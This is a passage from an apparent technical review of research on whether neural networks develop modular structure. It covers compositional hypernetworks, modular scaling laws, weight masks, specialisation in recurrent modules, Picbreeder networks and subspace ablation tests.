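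The result is compatible with the theory of range independence because it concerns how quickly solutions reduce the error, while that theory concerns how much energy finished networks use. A network trained long enough with strong energy penalties might end up with separate neurons even if shared neurons would learn faster.

### Which training tasks reveal the modules

If a network already has a modular design, its modules still have to come to match those of the task. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, asked which combinations of subtasks it has to see for this to happen. They used a "teacher" network to generate the tasks and a "student" network to learn them. Both were hypernetworks, networks that produce the weights of another network. The teacher's weights for a task are

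$$W(z) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} z_m\,\Theta_m,$$

where $\Theta_1,\dots,\Theta_M$ are the modules, each a complete set of first-layer weights, and $z_m$ is the amount of module $m$ that the task uses. The student sees the inputs and the teacher's answers but not the values of $z$.

Suppose there are six modules and each task combines two of them. The student trains on the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 5–6, and learns them perfectly. These pairs include every module, but the student will probably fail on the pair 1–6. The order of a network's hidden neurons is arbitrary, and the student may have learned modules 1 to 3 with one order and modules 4 to 6 with another. Adding module 1 to module 6 would then combine weights that belong to different neurons. Training on the pair 3–4 as well forces the two groups to use the same order, and the student can then solve any combination.

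The general theorem requires every module to appear in training and a chain of shared modules to connect all the tasks. The student must also have the same number of modules and hidden neurons as the teacher. If these and some technical conditions hold, a student that fits the training tasks perfectly will also fit every other combination of modules. In the example, three randomly drawn tasks from each of the five pairs would be enough, even though six modules form 15 pairs and many larger combinations.

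This condition requires much less of the data than range independence does, partly because the student is already designed for tasks that are sums of modules. Even then, the student recovers the modules only up to a linear transformation. Each of its modules may be a linear combination of several of the teacher's, so someone examining them one at a time might not recognise any of the original subtasks.

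Schug and colleagues tested the theory on more complicated teachers and on simulated agents that had to collect objects or reach goals. Hypernetworks did well on combinations withheld from training, while two standard non-modular methods did not. The hypernetworks did poorly if each training task used only one module, because nothing then connected the modules. When tasks switched modules fully on or off, the student recovered the teacher's modules noticeably less well once it had more than eight times as many hidden neurons as the teacher or more than twice as many modules. A student with enough spare modules could use a different one for each task without learning what the tasks have in common.

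The theorem assumes a perfect fit and does not show that training achieves one. Schug and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that gradient-based learning will reach the modular solution, even when that solution is the best possible. In their experiments, training sometimes came close when the network had a modular architecture of about the right size.

### How many examples a modular network needs

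A modular network could also need far fewer examples. Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, compared the two kinds of network on targets of the form

$$y(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j\big(U_j^{\top}x\big).$$

The input $x$ has $m$ dimensions, but each of the $k$ parts of the target depends on only a small number $b$ of combinations of them, given by the matrix $U_j$ for part $j$. A non-modular network has to learn a function of all $m$ dimensions, while each module of a modular network has to learn a function of only $b$ combinations.

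To make the problem tractable, Boopathy and colleagues treated a network's output as a linear function of its parameters. In their model of a non-modular network, the share of the target's variation that $p$ parameters leave out is

$$(p+1)^{-\Omega^{-m}},$$

where $\Omega$ is a constant greater than 1. If $\Omega$ is 2, then 99 parameters leave out 10 per cent of the variation when the input has one dimension, 56 per cent when it has three and 87 per cent when it has five. For a modular network, $b$ replaces $m$ in the corresponding term, so this share stays the same however many dimensions the full input has.

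Boopathy and colleagues conclude from this model that the number of examples a non-modular network needs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. For a modular network on a matching task, this number does not depend on the dimensions of the full input. Part of this contrast comes from the assumptions, because the formula for the variation left out already makes difficulty grow rapidly with dimension. They chose the formula to agree with earlier research, and their experiments with non-modular networks followed similar trends.

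The theory assumes that the network's modules match those of the task, but ordinary training did not reliably produce this match. On a task that required adding up sine waves, a modular network trained from random weights needed more examples than a non-modular one. On a nonlinear version of the task, the modular network had a lower error than the non-modular one (0.56 against 1.30).

Boopathy and colleagues therefore developed a procedure for choosing the modules' starting weights. It looks for the combinations of inputs that would let a network fit the training data with the smallest weights, assuming that the correct combinations make the data easier to fit. Ordinary gradient descent then trains the whole network. This reduced the error on the nonlinear task to 0.39, and on the original sine-wave task the modules came to line up with the true ones. But the researchers adapted the procedure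 to the modular structure of each problem, so the results don't show an unstructured network discovering modules by itself.

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) also reports that a built-in division between two inputs helped networks generalise far beyond their training data. Like Boopathy and colleagues' theory, this result shows a benefit of having the right modules but does not explain how a network would acquire them. Even when Boopathy and colleagues used the special starting weights, their networks still needed more examples as the number of input dimensions rose. They attribute this to the difficulty of training modular networks in high dimensions.

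## Experiments with tasks whose parts are known

A researcher who builds a task from known parts knows in advance what a matching module would be, and can then test whether ordinary training produces it. The easiest case is a single network trained on a set of unrelated problems.

### Several problems in one network

In *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017) combined three problems into one. For each problem, they passed 15 random inputs through a small network with random weights to get 15 outputs. They merged the three datasets and trained a new network with 45 inputs, 45 hidden neurons and 45 outputs. They then ignored the trained network's weak connections and grouped the neurons in each layer by their connections to the neighbouring layers. The groups matched the three original problems, and the network split into three independent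 networks.

These conditions strongly favoured modularity. The inputs to one problem carried no information about the outputs of another, so connections between problems could only add error. Training also penalised the absolute size of the weights, which pushes unhelpful connections towards zero.

Watanabe and colleagues then made the problems less independent by adding cross-links to the networks that generated the data. For example, the inputs of the first problem might also affect the hidden neurons of the second. With three problems and two sets of connections between layers, twelve cross-links are possible. The method recovered the three groups almost correctly with up to seven cross-links, but not with eight or more. This is weaker evidence of modularity than it may seem, because the method groups neurons with similar connections rather than finding groups with few connections between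 them. Neurons from one problem can have similar connections even when many of those connections lead to other problems.

They also compared modularity with error on new data, using 300 training runs for each setting. In most settings, the more modular networks had lower errors, with correlations as strong as −0.61. The relationship disappeared when they made the inputs of the three problems strongly dependent on one another. There was also almost no correlation (−0.03) in networks trained on statistics about Japanese municipalities, where nobody knew in advance what the parts should be.

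Connections alone do not show what a group of neurons does. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore searched for the weights that a trained network needs for each subtask. Their method learns a mask, which marks each weight as kept or removed. Every weight starts with a 90 per cent chance of being kept. Training on one subtask adjusts these chances while the weights themselves stay frozen, and a penalty favours removing weights that the subtask does not need. The weights that remain are the module for that subtask.

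The method can test for specialisation, where the network uses different weights for different functions, and for reuse, where it uses the same weights wherever it has to perform the same function.

To test specialisation, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two numbers and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input specified which one to perform. The two masks, which marked the weights for each operation, shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in between, so the networks had partly separated the operations. When the researchers kept only the weights for one operation, a feedforward network (one without feedback connections) tended to perform that operation even when the input specified the other. A recurrent network tended to give invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two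 operations were less separated.

To test reuse, they trained networks to do two separate additions, $a+b$ and $c+d$, each with its own inputs and outputs. A network could save weights by learning to add once and sending both pairs of numbers through the same neurons. The feedforward network received only one pair at a time, so it could have used the same neurons for both without interference. The accuracy of each network, in per cent, depended on which weights the researchers kept:

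| Weights kept | Feedforward, $a+b$ | Feedforward, $c+d$ | Recurrent, $a+b$ | Recurrent, $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for $a+b$ | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All except the mask for $a+b$ | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Mask for $c+d$ | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All except the mask for $c+d$ | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

Guessing gives 1 per cent accuracy. Removing the weights for either addition destroyed performance on that addition but left the other largely unaffected, a double dissociation. The removal tests matter because training a mask could, in principle, find weights that can do a subtask but that the full network does not use.

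The networks had therefore learned to add twice. This is a success if the goal is separate parts for separate subtasks, but Csordás and colleagues consider it a failure because each copy learns from only half the examples. Across the two experiments, how many weights the subtasks shared depended more on where the inputs and outputs were located than on how similar the operations were. A network may therefore develop separate parts because the problems arrive through separate inputs, rather than because they are separate problems. In a further test on translating simple commands into actions, Csordás and colleagues found weights that were used only for particular combinations of commands, even though the same rules applied to all the combinations.

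### Two modules with adjustable links

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, extended their experiment with two linked modules, varying one condition at a time to find out which ones lead to specialisation. Each module is a small recurrent network. The task is the same, so the only information the modules need to exchange is whether their digits are odd or even.

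Béna and Goodman varied the environment by changing how often the two digits were the same. They varied the network's resources by changing the number of neurons in each module and the number of connections between modules. They also compared networks in which each module received one digit with networks in which both modules received both digits.

Their measure of specialisation starts with $M(m,k)$, the strength of the link between module $m$ and digit $k$, on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1. The specialisation of the whole network is

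$$F=\tfrac12\,\Big|\big[M(1,1)-M(1,2)\big]-\big[M(2,1)-M(2,2)\big]\Big|.$$

Suppose a readout can identify the first digit from module 1 with 91 per cent accuracy and the second digit with 28 per cent. Chance is 10 per cent, so these accuracies become 0.9 and 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the difference is 0.7. If module 2 has the reverse pattern, $F$ is 0.7. If the readout is equally accurate for the two digits in each module, or both modules favour the same digit to the same degree, $F$ is 0.

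Béna and Goodman measured $M$ in three ways. As in the earlier version, they trained a new readout on one module, and they compared the module's activity before and after a change to one digit. For the third measure, they trained a readout on both modules, then ablated one and recorded the loss of accuracy. The three measures gave similar trends, but none of them directly tests whether the network uses a module's information about a digit to produce its own answer.

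As in the earlier version, structural modularity was a poor guide to specialisation. For these networks,

$$Q=\frac12\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of the possible connections between the modules that exist. With 25 neurons in each module, there are 625 possible connections in each direction, and Q reaches 0.4 when about 69 of them exist. Networks with a Q above 0.4 still showed only weak specialisation until Q came close to its maximum.

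The modules did not specialise when the digits were strongly correlated. They specialised more when the researchers replaced the digits with letters and drew the two letters from different sets. Béna and Goodman conclude that, in this setup, specialisation emerges only when the features of the environment are meaningfully separable. Part of this result may come from how specialisation was measured. If the two digits are usually the same, a module that identifies only its own digit also predicts the other one well, so it scores as unspecialised when the test pairs are as strongly correlated as the training pairs.

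Tighter limits on resources increased specialisation, but which resource mattered most depended on the inputs. When each module received only its own digit, the number of connections between modules had the largest effect. The experimenters had already separated these modules by assigning each one a digit, so the connections could only make them less separate.

When both modules received both digits, the wiring did not assign a digit to either one, so this is the better test of whether a division of labour can emerge. The modules did specialise, but less strongly. Specialisation depended mainly on module size, and appeared when each module was too small to identify both digits alone. A separable task was not enough in this version, because a large enough module could learn both parts.

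Specialisation was also stronger when both modules fed a common readout than when each had its own and the more confident readout determined the answer. In the second case, one module often produced all the answers and learned to predict both digits, while the other supplied it with information. Béna and Goodman point out that this is also a division of labour, but their measures do not detect it.

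They also found that specialisation could change while a network processed a single example. When many connections linked the modules, specialisation dropped as soon as they began to communicate. If only one digit was visible at first, both modules began to specialise in it. A trained network's specialisation score can therefore depend on when the researcher measures it.

All these networks were small and had two modules that the experimenters had defined in advance, so the measures would have missed any division of the task between groups of neurons that each spanned both modules. But a different setup also supports the finding that a separable task is not sufficient. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, recurrent networks trained on a memory task with two independent channels developed mixed selectivity without an added constraint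 to make two groups of neurons carry different information.

### Changing goals during training

Most of the evidence that changing goals produce modules comes from simulated evolution. A solvable model by Kashtan and colleagues suggests that changing goals could also produce modules under gradient descent, because the model's weights follow the slope of the fitness function. However, the model is a small linear system.

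Someone also posted an informal test online in response to the AI Safety Camp team's proposal for goals that never repeat. Each image showed two handwritten digits, $x$ and $y$, side by side, and each network had only two neurons in its second-to-last layer. One group of networks always had to output $x+y$, while the other had to output $ax+by$, where $a$ and $b$ were random nonzero whole numbers between −8 and 8 that changed after every ten passes through the data. Training lasted 100 passes, and both coefficients were 1 for the last ten, so each network in the second group trained on nine random goals and then on $x+y$.

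The experimenter kept one digit the same, replaced the other, and compared the network's activity before and after. If $v$ and $w$ are the two lists of activities, the measure is

$$\frac{|v-w|}{\sqrt{|v|\,|w|}},$$

where $|v|$ is the length of $v$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A network with a separate part for each digit should have a low score, because the part that processes the unchanged digit stays the same. The average was 0.68, give or take 0.02, over four runs with the fixed sum, and 0.55, give or take 0.05, over about four runs with changing coefficients. Some networks with changing coefficients failed to learn to predict anything.

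The difference is in the expected direction, but modularity is only one possible cause. A network that recognises digits poorly may respond weakly to a change of digit, which also lowers the score. The networks with changing coefficients had only ten passes to learn the plain sum. Constant activity unrelated to either digit lowers the score too, because it makes $v$ and $w$ longer without changing the distance between them.

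The measure also can't distinguish separate neurons from mixed ones. Suppose one network has two neurons with activities $x$ and $y$, while another has two with $(x+y)/\sqrt2$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt2$. Changing from the first pair to the second leaves all lengths and distances the same, so both networks get the same score for every pair of images.

It isn't clear that the changing coefficients should favour separate neurons in the first place. Every goal in the test satisfies

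$$ax+by=\frac{a+b}{2}(x+y)+\frac{a-b}{2}(x-y).$$

If the output is a weighted sum of the last two neurons, a network whose neurons encode $x+y$ and $x-y$ can meet any of the goals by changing only its output weights, just as a network with one neuron per digit can. A network trained with changing coefficients must retain both digits, while one trained on the fixed sum needs only their total. This difference could change the score without producing modules.

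The experimenter was not satisfied with the measure either. A better test would use many more runs, confirm that the two groups of networks were equally accurate, and ablate sets of neurons to see which digit each set was needed for. It would also need a control group whose goals changed just as often but did not share subtasks, since the change itself could affect the network. Until someone does this, it remains unclear whether changing goals produce modules under gradient descent.

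### The same picture from two kinds of search

How a network is trained can also affect its internal structure, even when the final task is the same. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that draw the same picture. Each network receives a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour, so running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture. Plotting a hidden neuron's activity across all the pixels gives a complete record of how that neuron responds.

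One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then changed the networks that generated the chosen pictures, occasionally adding neurons or connections, to produce the next generation. Users had no fixed target and chose whatever looked interesting. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

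Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved skull network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They then took the same architecture with new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two networks produced pictures that looked identical, but their hidden neurons differed. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and some neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes or mouth. The trained network's neurons formed an irregular patchwork, and the symmetry appeared only in the output, after 12 layers.

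Changing single weights revealed a similar contrast. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways with no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues selected examples that showed each network at its best, but they also published the results for every weight. They found the same pattern in two other Picbreeder pictures.

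Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because it uses separate mechanisms where one would do, for example to draw the two sides of the skull, and entangled because changing one feature also disturbs others. Their ideal is a "unified factored representation", which has one mechanism for each regularity and controls independent features separately. "Factored" is close to functional modularity, while "unified" describes the reuse that the double-addition networks lacked. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured and entangled networks, possibly including large language models.

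The comparison shows that gradient descent can fail to find a well-organised solution even when the architecture allows one. It is less informative about separable environments, because the trained network's data contained only one skull. The mouth never changed while the eyes stayed the same, so nothing in training rewarded controlling them separately.

By contrast, symmetry appeared in the evolved network's ancestors between the 20th and 36th iterations, well before any picture looked like a skull, and later pictures built on it. People also chose among variations at every step, which would favour networks whose features could change in ways people found interesting. This selection somewhat resembles changing goals. A test closer to the question would train one network on many skulls whose features vary independently. Kumar and colleagues suggest experiments with more skulls, and recognise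 that more examples could either unify the network or produce more fractures.

### Objections and later tests

One objection is that the trained network might be well organised along directions that combine many neurons, so looking at single neurons would hide its structure. To address this, Kumar and colleagues plotted the main directions of variation in each layer instead of the individual neurons, and also changed all the weights together along random directions. The trained skull still became distorted, while the evolved one continued to change in meaningful ways. The second test is more convincing because it does not depend on choosing the right directions in advance.

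Much less evidence supports extending these findings from small drawing networks to language models. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese in all three. They take this as a sign that it used different mechanisms for different objects. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but they argue that it could still be fractured internally. That is possible, but it would mean that neither the error nor its disappearance is good evidence about internal structure.

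The architecture may be part of the problem. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse wiring, reset its weights to random values and trained them by gradient descent. Many of the hidden neurons became symmetric. They also started with a dense trained network and repeatedly removed neurons that behaved almost the same as others in their layer, retraining after each round. This reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left it with more regular internal patterns.

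To score the networks, Do and colleagues changed one weight at a time and asked an AI model that can interpret images whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the share of weights for which the answer was yes. The evolved networks scored 0.63 for the skull, 0.86 for a butterfly and 0.57 for an apple. The best networks from the new pruning method scored 0.18, 0.28 and 0.24, while three standard pruning methods scored 0 with the same number of weights. The score peaked at a different number of layers for each picture and fell quickly with more or fewer layers.

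So gradient descent can produce some modularity when the wiring is suitable. But the score is an imperfect measure of modularity, because a picture can survive small changes even if separate weights don't control separate features. A weight that has almost no effect on the picture also passes the test.

It is also uncertain whether the lack of a fixed target explains the evolved networks' structure. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Woolley and Stanley in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets. The algorithm produced networks with many more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that evolution alone does not explain the structure. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which AI models instead of people chose the pictures. This version produced a cruder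 skull, whose network was less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent but had no separate controls for features such as the mouth or eyes. Human choices may therefore have contributed to the original result, although a comparison of single networks can't establish this.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) showed that gradient descent can produce more regular networks without open-ended search. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the activity of the first network's hidden neurons, and penalised the first network when the reconstruction was poor. With this penalty, a network trained to draw the Picbreeder butterfly developed hidden neurons that reflected the picture's symmetry much better, while the picture barely changed. This weakens the case that open-ended search is necessary, but regular activity does not imply modularity, because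 symmetric patterns are easy to compress whether or not the network controls the wings and body separately.

The internal differences can affect later learning. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, built small networks by hand to compute $y=|x|$ with a single weight that controls the slope on both sides of zero. They repeatedly trained these networks towards a different slope and back, using only examples with $x\ge0$, then measured the error where $x<0$. The hand-built networks forgot much less than networks trained from scratch, and Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage in drawing pictures. The advantage depended on small steps, because too large a change of slope could destroy the structure.

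Resistance to forgetting does not by itself show that a network is unified. A network with entirely separate weights for positive and negative inputs could also pass the slope test, because training on one side would not affect the other. Both the unified network and the one with separate weights are well organised, but only the one with separate weights has a module for each side.

Lehman and Stanley also point out that the same data can usually be unified in several equally plausible ways. For example, $|x|$ is identical to part of a repeating triangular wave between −1 and 1. A network could encode either the slope of two straight lines or the frequency of a wave, and each encoding would give it different parts to adjust. The data do not always determine which parts a well-organised network should have, so a network can divide a task sensibly without matching the experimenter's division.

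## Networks trained on many tasks: separate neurons or separate subspaces

In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give to monkeys. In one task, the network received a stimulus and had to respond in the same direction. In others, it had to respond in the opposite direction, retain the direction during a delay, or report which of two stimuli was stronger. All the tasks used the same stimulus inputs and the same outputs, and a separate "rule input" indicated which task to perform.

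In many of the trained networks, neurons formed clusters that were active in some tasks but not in others. Switching off a cluster harmed performance only on tasks that shared a particular computation. Whether clusters formed depended mainly on the activation function, the fixed curve that turns a neuron's total input into its output. More than 80 per cent of the networks with ReLU or softplus (a smooth, always positive curve with no upper limit) had more than five clusters. About 80 per cent of the networks with tanh, or with a version of tanh that cannot go below zero, had only two clusters, the fewest the method could report. Penalties on weights or activity made much less difference. All these networks learned the same tasks, so the tasks alone did not determine whether neurons specialised.

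### Computations shared across tasks

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) used 15 similar tasks to study what the clusters do. They looked for fixed points, patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. A network can store a direction, for example, using a ring of fixed points, one for each direction. After the stimulus disappears, the activity settles at the matching point and stays there.

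One test of whether two tasks used the same fixed points changed the rule input in small steps from one task's setting to the other's. In many pairs of tasks with similar requirements, the relevant fixed points moved smoothly, which suggests that the tasks shared them. In a pair with different requirements, the relevant fixed point jumped. Switching off a cluster of neurons disrupted the fixed points for one computation, such as producing a delayed response, and impaired performance on the tasks that needed it.

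The networks could also reuse these computations in a new task. Driscoll and colleagues trained some networks on only two tasks, one that required responding in the opposite direction and one that required memory. They then trained these networks to remember a direction and respond in the opposite one, allowing only the connections from the new rule input to change. These networks learned the new task about as quickly as networks already trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had not been trained to reverse a direction learned it more slowly and less reliably.

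The clusters therefore matched computations rather than whole tasks. Csordás and colleagues' networks, by contrast, learned addition twice when the two additions had separate inputs and outputs. The cognitive tasks shared their stimulus inputs and outputs, which may have made reuse easier. A shortage of neurons doesn't seem to explain the reuse, because networks nearly ten times as large, trained on two tasks without noise, still shared fixed points.

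A network trained on a single task can also form clusters. In *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024) trained a network to decide which of two stimuli came from the distribution with the higher mean. They grouped neurons whose activity rose and fell together and found four groups. One tracked evidence for the first stimulus, another tracked evidence for the second, and the other two responded at the beginning and end of the waiting period.

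### Why the activation function matters

Driscoll and colleagues found similar clusters in tanh networks, but the clusters didn't line up with individual neurons. They argue that computations that might interfere need perpendicular subspaces. As in Dorrell and colleagues' theory, these subspaces tend to line up with neurons when activity is penalized and can't be negative, whereas activity in tanh networks can be negative.

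This can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues also tested a version of tanh that couldn't go negative, and it too produced few clusters. Tanh's upper limit might also matter, but the evidence is mixed. In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, networks with sigmoid neurons, whose output is never negative but has an upper limit, behaved more like ReLU networks than like tanh networks. However, that paper compared how activity changed over time, not whether neurons formed clusters.

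In animals, separate neurons and separate subspaces may occur together. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, found that monkeys' brains used the same subspaces for the same kind of information in several related tasks. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* also reports shared subspaces, but in its data the responses of individual neurons were not randomly mixed.

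Face and object recognition are a more natural pair of tasks. In 2022, Dobs and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture, one on faces and the other on objects. As *A tale of two lexica* describes, each network did worse on the other's task than the network trained for it. The two tasks therefore seem to benefit from different features, which could favour separating those features in a single network trained on both. But comparing two separately trained networks can't show whether a single network would separate them.

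### More tasks and fewer neurons

If tasks compete for neurons, adding tasks might increase modularity, especially in a small network. In *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, Wu and Gu (2024) tested this by training networks of 64, 32, 25 and 16 neurons on different numbers of Yang and colleagues' tasks. They calculated a Q score from the absolute values of the recurrent weights.

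In networks of 64 and 32 neurons, modularity did not appear to be related to the number of tasks. In the two smaller sizes, networks trained on more tasks had higher modularity scores (Q). These networks also performed worse on average, which suggests that they had too few neurons for all the tasks. This resembles Béna and Goodman's finding that two modules split a job only when neither was large enough to do all of it.

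Wu and Gu's evidence is less direct because they did not test what the modules did. They also don't report comparing the networks with versions whose weights were shuffled. Training on more tasks could make the weights more uneven, which might raise Q without producing meaningful modules. All the tasks came from the same related set, so the experiment varied how many tasks the network learned rather than how separable they were.

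Their second experiment changed how the networks acquired connections. One group started with 84 neurons and no recurrent connections, then gained ten connections every 500 batches of training until they had 800. Another group had 800 from the start. The growing networks became more modular whether connections were placed at random, according to distance, or by a combination of the two. Training mixed the tasks throughout in both groups, so this experiment does not show whether learning tasks one after another has the same effect.

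A later preprint, *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture*, compares the training schedules. Networks that learned several tasks together were more modular than those that learned one, particularly when the tasks exceeded the network's capacity. Networks that learned the tasks incrementally were the most modular.

An earlier finding by Yang and colleagues seems to point the other way, since neurons became more mixed when networks learned tasks in sequence with a method that protected the weights most important for earlier tasks. Many neurons took part about equally in two tasks that required attending to different stimuli, as did neurons recorded in monkeys performing similar tasks. The results could still be compatible, because the preprint's result is about the network's structure, while Yang and colleagues' is about what individual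 neurons respond to. Protecting old weights may also matter more than the order of the tasks.

### Three levels of separation

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, developed a way to test whether networks with mixed neurons have separate subspaces. If $h$ is the list of a layer's activities, they apply a transformation $Q$ (not to be confused with the Q score) that divides the result into three parts:

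$$z = Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,].$$

The part $z_A$ should support function A, and $z_B$ should support function B, while $z_{\text{res}}$ contains everything else. The three levels differ in which $Q$ they allow.

At the neuron level, $Q$ can only reorder neurons, so each neuron belongs entirely to one part. At the orthogonal level, $Q$ can also rotate the activity, so each part can combine many neurons, but the parts stay perpendicular. At the linear level, $Q$ can be any reversible linear map whose condition number is below a limit. The condition number is the ratio of the map's largest stretch to its smallest, across all directions. Each level includes the one before it.

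When two neurons carry $x+y$ and $x-y$, as in the earlier examples, a rotation is enough to separate $x$ from $y$. If they carry $x+y$ and $y$ instead, no rotation works, because the directions for $x$ and $y$ are 45 degrees apart. A linear map can still separate the variables, since subtracting the second neuron from the first gives $x$ and the second neuron already carries $y$.

For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained $Q$ so that a simple readout could obtain the answer to task A from $z_A$ and the answer to task B from $z_B$. They then ran the network on new trials, set one part to zero at every time step, and converted the result back into neural activity. Their score for double dissociation is

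$$\text{DDI}=\max\Big(\min(\Delta_A^{\text{sel}},\Delta_B^{\text{sel}})-\max(\Delta_A^{\text{col}},\Delta_B^{\text{col}}),\;0\Big).$$

Here $\Delta^{\text{sel}}$ is the loss of accuracy on the task an ablation should harm, and $\Delta^{\text{col}}$ is the loss on the task it should spare. The score is positive only if the smaller intended loss exceeds the larger unintended loss.

The main comparison used two of Yang and colleagues' tasks that have no computation in common. In "Anti", the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In "DM1", it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. To measure how specialised each neuron was, Saha and colleagues used Yang and colleagues' formula,

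$$\text{FTV}=\frac{V_A-V_B}{V_A+V_B},$$

where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the variances of the neuron's activity across trials of each task. They counted a neuron as specialised if FTV was above 0.5 or below −0.5, which means that its variance was more than three times as large in one task as in the other. By this standard, 74 per cent of neurons were specialised in softplus networks and 30 per cent in tanh networks.

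The double-dissociation scores were:

| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, ranked by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better way to divide the tanh neurons raised the first score only to 0.08. The tanh network therefore separated clearly into subspaces but almost not at all into groups of neurons.

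The highest score to expect here is about 0.75 to 0.8, which ablations would reach if each reduced one task to guessing and left the other unharmed. Intact networks were more than 95 per cent accurate, and guessing is right 20 per cent of the time because an answer counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target. The softplus subspaces come close to this maximum, but the tanh network's separation is incomplete.

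### What the extra freedom could explain

Some of the increase in score at the more flexible levels is to be expected, because the maps have more adjustable numbers. For a network of 256 neurons, a rotation has 32,640 and a general linear map has 65,536. While training each map, Saha and colleagues also kept the version that did best on a measure closely related to the final score, and the 0.47 for tanh is the best result from several settings of the linear map. They tested the maps on 500 new trials per task, so the maps probably didn't just fit noise in the training trials. But a search this flexible might still be able to separate any two tasks.

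The search does not separate every pair of tasks. Two control pairs each combined DM1 with a variant of it. One variant adds a delay, and the other requires the network to ignore a second set of stimuli. Both share most of their computation with DM1, so they should be hard to separate from it. Even with the best settings for the linear map, the scores were at most 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks.

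The control pairs also suggest that removing the signal that identifies a task is not enough to produce a double dissociation. Ablating a subspace might remove this signal rather than the computation that solves the task, because each task has its own rule input. But the control pairs' rule inputs were just as distinct, and those pairs showed no double dissociation.

Saha and colleagues ran more controls on ten tanh networks trained on a different task, in which a cue determines whether the network should report the motion or the colour of a stimulus. Reordering or rotating the neurons gave scores near zero, but linear maps averaged 0.26. For each network, they also tried 100 random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts but in different directions, which averaged 0.0009. Maps trained with the correct answers shuffled averaged 0.01. The separation therefore depends on finding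 the right directions, not just on how much the map can stretch the activity.

Saha and colleagues also report accuracies that show how large the separation is in practice:

| Part ablated | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
| Everything else | 72% | 72% |

Removing either subspace lowers accuracy on one task to close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and leaves the other task almost unaffected. But removing everything else harms both tasks, which means that they also depend on shared or duplicated information.

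In the same networks, one direction predicted motion strength fairly well, and another predicted colour strength. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A direction can therefore carry information without the network's accuracy depending on that direction, so a successful readout is weaker evidence of modularity than an ablation.

These controls are strong evidence that the subspaces are real in these networks. They also suggest that the separation follows the structure of the tasks, because only the unrelated tasks separated. But that conclusion is based on only three pairs from one set of tasks, and Saha and colleagues did not vary how much the tasks shared while keeping everything else the same.

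### Content and style, syntax and meaning

Saha and colleagues applied the same three levels to networks trained on images and text. For images, they separated content (what a picture shows) from style (its colours and textures). They redrew each of 800 photographs in the style of each of 800 paintings, which gave 640,000 training images. The map learned to place images with the same content close together in one subspace and images with the same style close together in the other.

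They tested it on 100 new scenes, each in 100 new styles, so each image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. They then found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. In Swin-Base, an image-recognition network, neighbours in the style subspace were 16.1 times as likely to share the image's style as neighbours in the content subspace. Neighbours in the content subspace were 5.3 times as likely to share its content as neighbours in the style subspace. Rotation gave ratios of 7.2 for style and 2.6 for content, while separating neurons gave about 1.1 and 1.0, where 1 means no separation.

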